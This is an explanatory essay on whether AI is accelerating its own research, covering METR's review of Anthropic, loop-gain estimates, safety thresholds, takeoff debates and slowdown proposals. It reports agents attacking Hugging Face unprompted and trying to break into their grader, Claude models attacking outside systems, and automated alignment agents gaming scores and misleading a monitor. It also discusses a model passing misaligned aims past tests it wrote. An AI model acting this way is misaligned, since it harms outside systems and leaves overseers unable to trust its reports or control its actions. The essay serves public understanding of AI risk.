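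The three rising estimates all use Anthropic's index and many of the same models, so they are weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. The speedup surprised some people who had thought about it closely. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to Mowshowitz. But the extrapolation assumes that a trend about a year old will continue, and a temporary burst of growth would look the same at this stage.

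Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by how much. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying the details would help competitors go faster too.

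### The thresholds developers use

AI companies have tried to decide in advance how much acceleration would call for stronger precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold that AI can cross in either of two ways:

- AI could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost.
- Automation could dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, so that two years of progress take one.

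In the second case, the acceleration has to come from AI, not from hiring more people or buying more chips. Anthropic designed the threshold to be crossed early in a possible feedback loop, before progress becomes extremely fast.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold for what it calls critical self-improvement. A model meets it by acting as a superhuman research scientist, or by cutting the time a generation of progress takes to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

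In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that this finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In April Anthropic said the same of Mythos Preview, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Only one of the 18 staff it surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. In July Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold either.

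METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed in part. It accepted that July's models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a prospectus amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

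METR's published figures put the speedup from AI slightly below 2x. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for more than half of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress between about 1.45 and 1.9 times as fast. The uncertainty range includes 2x, and Anthropic's policy gives doubling only as an example. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the threshold has been crossed.

A doubling would still not show that the acceleration sustains itself, because the growth rate could rise once and then stay constant.

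### Estimating the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the research loop is strong enough. Their estimate follows one improvement around the loop in three steps:

1. A better model adds to research effort. Suppose that each extra ECI point raises total research effort by a fraction *x*.
2. More research effort produces better algorithms. They assume returns to research of 1, so 1 per cent more effort eventually makes algorithms 1 per cent more efficient.
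3. Better algorithms raise capability. Among past models, 1 per cent more training computation went with about 0.065 more ECI points. They assume that 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

One ECI point therefore leads to 1 × 6.5 × *x* further points, which is the loop gain. An acceleration sustains itself if the gain exceeds 1, so *x* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by more than about 15 per cent for the acceleration to sustain itself.

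To estimate *x*, the paper starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from nothing to 4x over those 16 points, and if research effort rose just as much, then

*x* = ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.09.

Using the natural logarithm (ln) to spread the fourfold increase evenly over the 16 points gives about 9 per cent per point. The loop gain is then 0.56. Each improvement leads to a further one about half its size, then another about a third of the original size, and so on, for a total of 2.3 times the original. The loop more than doubles the effect of other research but would fade if outside inputs stopped growing.

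With the paper's higher estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year instead of threefold, returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold for *x* falls to about 0.07. The table shows the loop gain for both estimates at three levels of uplift.

| Uplift gained over 16 points | *x* | Loop gain if efficiency triples every year | Loop gain if efficiency grows tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
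| 4x | 0.087 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2x | 0.043 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.4x | 0.021 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

With 4x uplift, whether the feedback loop sustains itself depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. The loop fades under either estimate with the 1.4x to 2x uplifts from METR's survey.

The 4x case may be too high, because the calculation combines figures for two different models. The staff who reported 4x were using Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own index put Mythos Preview almost five points above Opus 4.7, and so perhaps four above Opus 4.8. Spreading the uplift over 20 points instead of 16 lowers *x* to 0.07, just below the threshold even if efficiency grows tenfold a year. However, the two indexes use slightly different scales.

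An average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase in *x*. Cunningham and colleagues think *x* is probably rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. As a rough check, Anthropic's staff more recently reported an uplift of about 6x with Mythos 5 and 12x with the best unreleased model. If efficiency triples every year, this doubling meets the threshold only if the newer model is less than 4.5 points better. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the limit is about 9.4 points. At METR's estimate of the recent pace, Anthropic's models gain 4.5 points in about two months and 9.4 in about four. The reports were a few months apart, so this evidence, like the average, leaves the question open.

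The paper concludes that the research loop was probably not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. It appeared two months before METR's findings and describes its calculation as very rough. It also leaves out the loops in which AI earns money that pays for more chips.

### Why research speeds up less than researchers do

These estimates treat a fourfold gain in employees' productivity as a fourfold gain in research effort. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't automatically increase.

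Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives a simple formula for how long a project takes when people and machines can work at the same time. It takes at least as long as the slower of the two. If a project needs 100 days of work by researchers and 40 days of experiments, and AI makes the researchers four times as productive, their part takes 25 days. The experiments still take 40 days, so the whole project goes from 100 days to 40, which is only 2.5 times as fast. Making the researchers 12 times as productive would not shorten it further.

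Another approach weights each input by its share of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing AI models went on researchers' pay. If labour has a weight of one third, making it four times as productive multiplies total research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. *x* then falls from 0.09 to 0.03, and the loop gain is well below 1 under either assumption about algorithmic efficiency. This method assumes that labour's share stays the same while its productivity changes greatly, which is doubtful.

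In April, Anthropic estimated from its own data that uplift would have to be roughly 40x, ten times the reported 4x, to double the overall pace of progress. If progress rises with a fixed power of uplift, this implies that 4x uplift makes progress about 1.3 times as fast and 12x uplift about 1.6 times. The estimate for 12x lies within the range of 1.45 to 1.9 implied by METR's findings. This agreement is encouraging but may be a coincidence, because employees' estimates of their uplift are rough.

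Staff uplift can also leave out some of AI's contribution. An agent that runs a whole project alone adds research effort that employees may not count as their own. A model that chooses better experiments gets more from the same chips, as the TasteVal results suggested. Human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon become more important. If so, employee surveys will become a less accurate measure of how much AI contributes.

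### What evidence of a self-sustaining loop would look like

Faster progress alone can't show that a feedback loop sustains itself, because new chips, new staff or one unusually good idea can also speed up progress. It would be much stronger evidence if each generation of models made further improvements of comparable size at a lower cost than the generation before. The improvements would have to be on problems that AI agents had not already worked on, because agents may have used up the improvements within their reach on older problems. The pattern would have to continue for several generations, since a growth spurt could produce it once or twice. The fall in cost would also have to remain after accounting for growth in computing power, staff and data from outside the loop.

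Sunehag defines a similar test, called positive recursive gain. A system passes if it helps build its successor and the successor then needs less work to achieve another improvement of similar size, or achieves a larger one with the same resources. He reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a series of systems in which every successor passes.

Suppose an AI model needs 1,000 chip-hours to find a way to cut the compute used to train its successor by 10 per cent. The successor needs 800 chip-hours to find another 10 per cent cut, and the model after that needs 650. This series counts as self-sustaining if each model helped to make the next. To find out, researchers could retrain the successor without the first model's improvement and see whether it becomes worse at finding the next one.

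The second model must find a new improvement comparable to the first model's. If it needed only 800 chip-hours to rediscover the first model's improvement, it would be better at solving an old problem, but it might be no better at making further progress.

On a fixed stock of chips, Sunehag's test matches the condition from Jones's equation. The earlier example of accelerating AI research passes the test, because each doubling of efficiency took about 7 per cent less time than the last on the same chips and so used about 7 per cent less computation. In the example where progress slowed, each doubling used about 7 per cent more computation than the last, so it fails.

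Progress can speed up even when each improvement takes more computation than the last, if the stock of chips grows fast enough. If the next improvement needs twice as much computation but the company has three times as many chips, that improvement arrives in two thirds of the time. Sunehag argues that AI companies could be in this position. Developers and coding agents made 7.38 billion changes to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, and companies train new models on some of that code. AI can help create more training material and so speed up progress even while improvements become harder to find.

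METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the recent trend, but running AI researchers also takes chips, which is a serious problem for interpreting the trend. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If a company gets more from AI researchers because it runs far more of them, its progress may slow once it can't add more chips.

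Whether improvements are getting easier also depends on what counts as work. Suppose that one improvement takes 100 hours of researchers' time and 1,000 chip-hours, and the next takes 20 hours and 5,000 chip-hours. The second takes a fifth of the human effort but five times the computation. Sunehag therefore counts the two separately. The shift may suit a company with plenty of chips and few researchers, but it doesn't show that the AI has become more efficient at improving its successors.

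Even if each new model reduces the compute needed for an improvement, progress may not accelerate for long. The compute needed could fall from 1,000 chip-hours to 800, 700 and 650, and get ever closer to 600 without reaching it. The growth rate would rise, then level off. To distinguish this from lasting acceleration, researchers would have to check whether the reductions were shrinking.

Nobody has published a series of this kind. METR's expenditure horizons for the NanoGPT speedrun come closest, but they cover only one task, and agents had already contributed some of the improvements to it. A better experiment would use a set of training programs that people had optimised for a long time and kept private. Each new generation of models would get a program that no agent had seen, and the testers would record how much computation and human time the models needed to achieve a given improvement.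 Assigning the programs at random would keep differences in difficulty from producing a false trend.

AI companies could release some useful figures sooner. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for the growth rate of their algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produced, and the split of their research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models. The growth rate would show which column of the table above applies, and the spending split would give a better estimate of how much research speeds up when researchers work faster. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how fast its models are improving.

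## Why this route to rapid progress is considered dangerous

The faster AI research goes, the less time people have to notice and correct mistakes. That is true of any rapid progress, but progress through software raises extra concerns because it needs no new factories, it can happen inside a single company, and outsiders may not see it.

A company that wants ten times as many chips has to order them, build data centres and find the electricity, which takes years. If it instead finds a way to run its AI systems ten times as efficiently, it can install the new code on its existing chips almost at once and run a million AI researchers instead of 100,000.

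*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that AI self-improvement will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". It compares the public to a bystander who sees one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300. The bystander sees only two very fast cars, even though the difference is enormous for the drivers.

Software research is harder to keep secret if it needs large experiments, because data centres are difficult to hide. People can also block them, and Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. But nobody can tell from outside a data centre what its chips are doing or how efficient its software is. METR could estimate the acceleration at Anthropic only because the company gave it access to private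 data.

### Whether safety research can keep up

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research, deliberation inside AI companies and society's efforts to understand what is happening.

Suppose a company takes six months to build a new model and four months to check that it is safe. AI then makes building three times as fast but does not speed up checking. A new model now arrives every two months, so two more are ready by the time the company has checked the first. The company must either hold them back and risk falling behind its competitors, or use models it has not checked.

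AI might speed up the checking too. The best test of this so far concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten known failures, such as deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. The study came out of Anthropic in August. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model so that it misbehaved less. They worked for up to 48 hours, repeating four steps:

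1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results of the other four agents.
2. It chooses a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring model checks the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scores it.

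The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero if it left even one of them unimproved. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents found improvements for all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The top method for each failure also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

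Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. By the study's hourly rates, running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, not counting the chips for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. Because the scores are noisy, the best of those 150 is also partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

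A second experiment came closer to what a company would need during rapid progress. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, while the version Anthropic released scored 72 per cent. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, which covered only the same ten failures.

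These results show that AI can speed up alignment research when somebody has already found a way to measure the failure, but they are much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may not notice their errors. Some failures may also appear only after a model has worked for days. If each test took three days instead of half an hour, five agents would need three months to try 150 methods. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

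Suppose that three of the company's four months of checking are spent on failures with good benchmarks, and AI makes this part ten times as fast. The checks then take 1.3 months, which is fast enough for a new model every two months but not every month. Speeding up the benchmark work further wouldn't change this, because the other checks would still take a month. Whether safety research keeps up therefore depends mostly on the part that AI can't yet speed up.

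### Institutions that move slowly

Governments may find it even harder to keep up. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Cunningham and colleagues add that fast change may do more harm than the same change spread over many years. Some economists think this was true of the "China shock", the rapid growth of Chinese imports that put many American factory workers out of work. Rapid change could also give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to take control of institutions.

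However, slow institutions and physical processes would limit how fast AI changes most people's lives. Anthropic points out that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. Such delays would slow many harms as well as benefits, but they would do little against a harm that spreads through computers, such as a cyberattack.

### Fewer chances to learn from weaker models

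In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to. The agents also tried to break into the system that graded them. The damage was small, and AI companies learned about a serious problem from models too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Faster progress could remove such opportunities. Ord argues that if each new model is a much larger improvement on the last, society can't learn from the harm that models of intermediate ability would have done. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) applies this reasoning to the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast.

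Faster progress does not have to mean larger jumps, because companies can release models more often. If models gain 14 ECI points a year and a new one comes out every six months, each is 7 points better than the last. If the pace doubles, a company can keep the jumps at 7 points by releasing a model every three months. People would still see the intermediate models but would have half as long to study each one. They would not see any models that the company used only internally.

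People learn little from even a weak model if they don't know what to look for. Claude models also attacked outside systems during tests, and Anthropic later admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment. The incidents led Anthropic to add tests for this behaviour, as advocates of gradual progress would expect, but the improvement came only after the models had done something wrong.

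### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

When people build every model, a misaligned one can do harm while it is in use but has little influence on later models. Ord warns that once AI systems write the training data, tests and code for their successors, a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all those that follow.

Flaws could also spread unintentionally. Anthropic describes a future in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds as they build their successors, until people lose control. Whether this happens depends on how often each model misbehaves relative to the one that built it, a ratio much like the loop gain. If a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 tasks and the ratio is 1.5, its tenth successor misbehaves in about 58 of every 10,000. With a ratio of 0.5, the problem almost disappears over the same number of generations. Nobody has measured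 this ratio for current models.

To pass on its aims, a model would have to solve the alignment problem itself. Training is unreliable, so a successor might end up with different aims from both its developers and the model that built it. A model that took this risk into account might not build a more powerful successor at all. A model trying to pass on its aims would also have to get past the tests and monitors at every step, although these offer less protection if that same model wrote them.

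The study of automated alignment researchers offers some early evidence. Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 examples that changed how a stronger model behaved, so a weaker model can already influence a stronger one. In the main experiments, agents were also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor. All the cheating that Chen and colleagues describe was meant to raise the score, not to give the trained model different aims. The agents often revealed their plans in their written reasoning, which made them easier to catch, but a more capable model might not reveal its plans.

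### When a small lead becomes a large one

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. Its systems are about 19 per cent more capable than the rival's if AI capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the capability gap keeps widening even though the rival stays three months behind.

Ord thinks recursive self-improvement makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. Cunningham and colleagues ask readers to imagine Anthropic or the US government with capabilities far beyond everyone else's. Such a lead could be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted, because nobody else could restrain the owners.

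The danger is much smaller if discoveries spread quickly. In their 2008 debate on what researchers now call takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether they would. Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor considering a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve each other. The company plans to keep the improvements secret and use them only to make better tools, until it can produce almost anything more cheaply than its competitors and take over most of the world economy.

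Hanson thought an investor should doubt this plan. Many tools help to make better tools, but the gains usually spread through trade and imitation. Industry greatly raised the world's growth rate, yet no single factory took over the economy. Hanson accepted that machines as capable as people could make growth jump again, and in an article the same year he suggested that the world economy might then double in a week to a month. But he expected many companies to share in this growth, because AI developers who bought and copied each other's work would outpace one who made everything alone.

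Robin Hanson compared UberTool with the work of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart's team built computer tools meant to help them build better tools. Many of the ideas succeeded, but mostly in other people's products, and the team never pulled far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had improved only a small part of the team's work and left their brains unchanged, whereas an AI system could rewrite its own thinking. He also doubted that developers could easily transfer parts between AI systems with different designs, so a successful project might gain little from trade and lose little by keeping its discoveries to itself.

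The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions. Discoveries such as the training method Muon spread between companies, as Hanson would have expected. But Anthropic redacted much of METR's report to avoid helping competitors, and its staff use models that nobody outside can buy. Alberto, in the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judges that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. However, that leaves two leading companies rather than one, and neither has the kind of lead Yudkowsky imagined.

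### Why a slow takeoff could still be fast

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that takeoff would probably be "slow", meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the present rate. Even this "slow" takeoff would transform the world faster than the Industrial Revolution did.

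His main reason was that somebody will build an AI system that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is excellent at it. The mediocre system will already speed up research a little and change the economy, so by the time the excellent one arrives, the world will have had some warning and many others will have powerful AI too.

Christiano also answered Yudkowsky's argument from evolution, in which a modest change in brain size took our ancestors from ape-like abilities to science. He replied that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to invent technology, so it may have missed easy improvements for a long time. AI companies, by contrast, are looking for useful abilities, so he thinks they will probably find the intermediate steps.

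Coding assistants were mediocre for years and their contribution to AI research grew gradually, which fits Christiano's picture of progress. But he also expected large effects on the economy before the most extreme progress in AI. In 2026, research at Anthropic accelerated while most executives in a large survey still reported no effect of AI on their firms. If most of the gains stay inside AI laboratories, economic statistics may give much less warning than he hoped.

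### Which dangers remain if growth is merely faster

In the most extreme scenario, one company goes from human-level AI to something far beyond it within months, using the chips it already has. For this to happen, AI must do most of the research, and each improvement must lead to further ones at least as large, despite harder problems and a shortage of experiments. Each round of improvement must also be short. The gains must extend from optimising code to abilities that matter outside the laboratory, and competitors must fail to copy them in time.

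Most of the dangers need much less than this:

| Danger | What it requires | Does it need a self-sustaining loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research falls behind | AI speeds up capability research more than safety research | No |
| People can't learn from weaker models | Models improve faster than people can study them | No |
| Flaws pass to later models | AI does much of the training work, and tests miss the flaws | No |
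| One developer gains a decisive lead | Fast growth, and discoveries that stay secret | No, but a loop would make it more likely |

A single lasting jump in the growth rate would be enough to create the first two dangers. If research became ten times as fast and stayed at that pace, safety researchers would have about five weeks for what used to take a year. Flaws could be passed on over decades if people stopped checking the work, so that danger depends even less on speed.

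The danger still depends on how much AI speeds up progress. If progress becomes only 20 per cent faster, companies and governments can probably adapt by hiring more safety researchers and testing models sooner. The argument for strong measures therefore depends on progress becoming much faster than the checks on it, not on proof that an intelligence explosion will happen.

### Reporting and outside evaluators

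The mildest proposals would make the process easier to see. Ord calls for companies to report generation times, and Cunningham and colleagues ask for research spending figures. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also suggests watching for signs of automation inside AI companies. Such reporting would take little effort and could show whether the feedback was getting stronger. But it would not slow progress, and outsiders would have to trust figures that a company might have reason to embellish.

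In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company should give a permanent team of outside evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators would examine training methods as well as finished models, check whether the company kept its safety promises, and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

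In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. By then, six technology companies had signed a voluntary agreement with the White House that recommended similar steps. Voluntary access is weak because a company can withdraw it or decide what the evaluators may publish, whereas bank supervisors have legal authority. Evaluators also learn nothing about a company that refuses them access, and that company may be the one taking the most risks.

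### Limits on speed

Other proposals would restrict the process itself. Ord mentions a limit on how much capability may increase each month, mandatory pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on some methods of recursive self-improvement. In November, Amodei listed five principles for US legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

A limit on capability would need a measure that companies could not easily manipulate. If the law allowed a gain of one ECI point a month, a company would learn whether a model complied only after training it, and could stay under the limit by neglecting the skills the benchmarks test. Anthropic's figures showed that the measured pace can also change greatly with the choice of models and benchmarks.

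A limit on the number of chips AI researchers may use would be easier to check, but it would have to tighten as software became more efficient.

A limit that covers public releases but not research would not interrupt the feedback loop, which runs on models inside the company. According to Outlook India, Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. This would give society some protection from misuse, but it could leave the public knowing even less about the models.

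### The dispute over slowing down

Amodei's September essay called for slower progress across the whole industry, a goal it shares with the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which it links to. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Companies in democratic countries would first agree on common standards and limits, with government help where competition law might forbid such agreements. Governments would then seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states.

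Amodei saw little point in a slowdown when others called for one in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any great extent, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study these dangers. Today's models can do both, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. The study of automated researchers gives some support for this, since agents that can test 150 methods in two days could do a great deal in a year. But extra time helps only if companies spend it on safety and know what to look for.

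The main objection to a slowdown, which Anthropic raised in June, is that it may hand the lead to somebody less careful. A company that pauses alone changes only who is in front. An agreement between several countries would need a way to verify that everyone had slowed down, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. The countries would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. The temptation to cheat would be strong, because anyone who secretly continued could take the lead.

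Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He still favoured slower progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would combine this with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The restrictions might preserve the American lead, but they also give China a reason to distrust the proposal.

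Neither government accepted a slowdown. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development. But the two countries agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which requires far less trust than a joint limit on research.

A year's delay could also lead to many deaths if Amodei is right about AI's benefits. He expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Other critics think his proposal is too weak and want AI development to stop altogether. Some suspect the proposal is advertising for Anthropic before the company sells shares to the public.

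Rival AI companies could in principle slow down together if they had enough trust and transparency, according to a game-theory analysis by researchers at MIT and Columbia University described in the newsletter Import AI (2026). For example, two companies might both prefer a slower race but each fear that the other will secretly speed up. If each can see what the other is doing, it can slow down without giving its rival a hidden advantage. Evaluators inside both companies could provide some of that information, but for companies in China and the United States, governments would first have to let the evaluators in.
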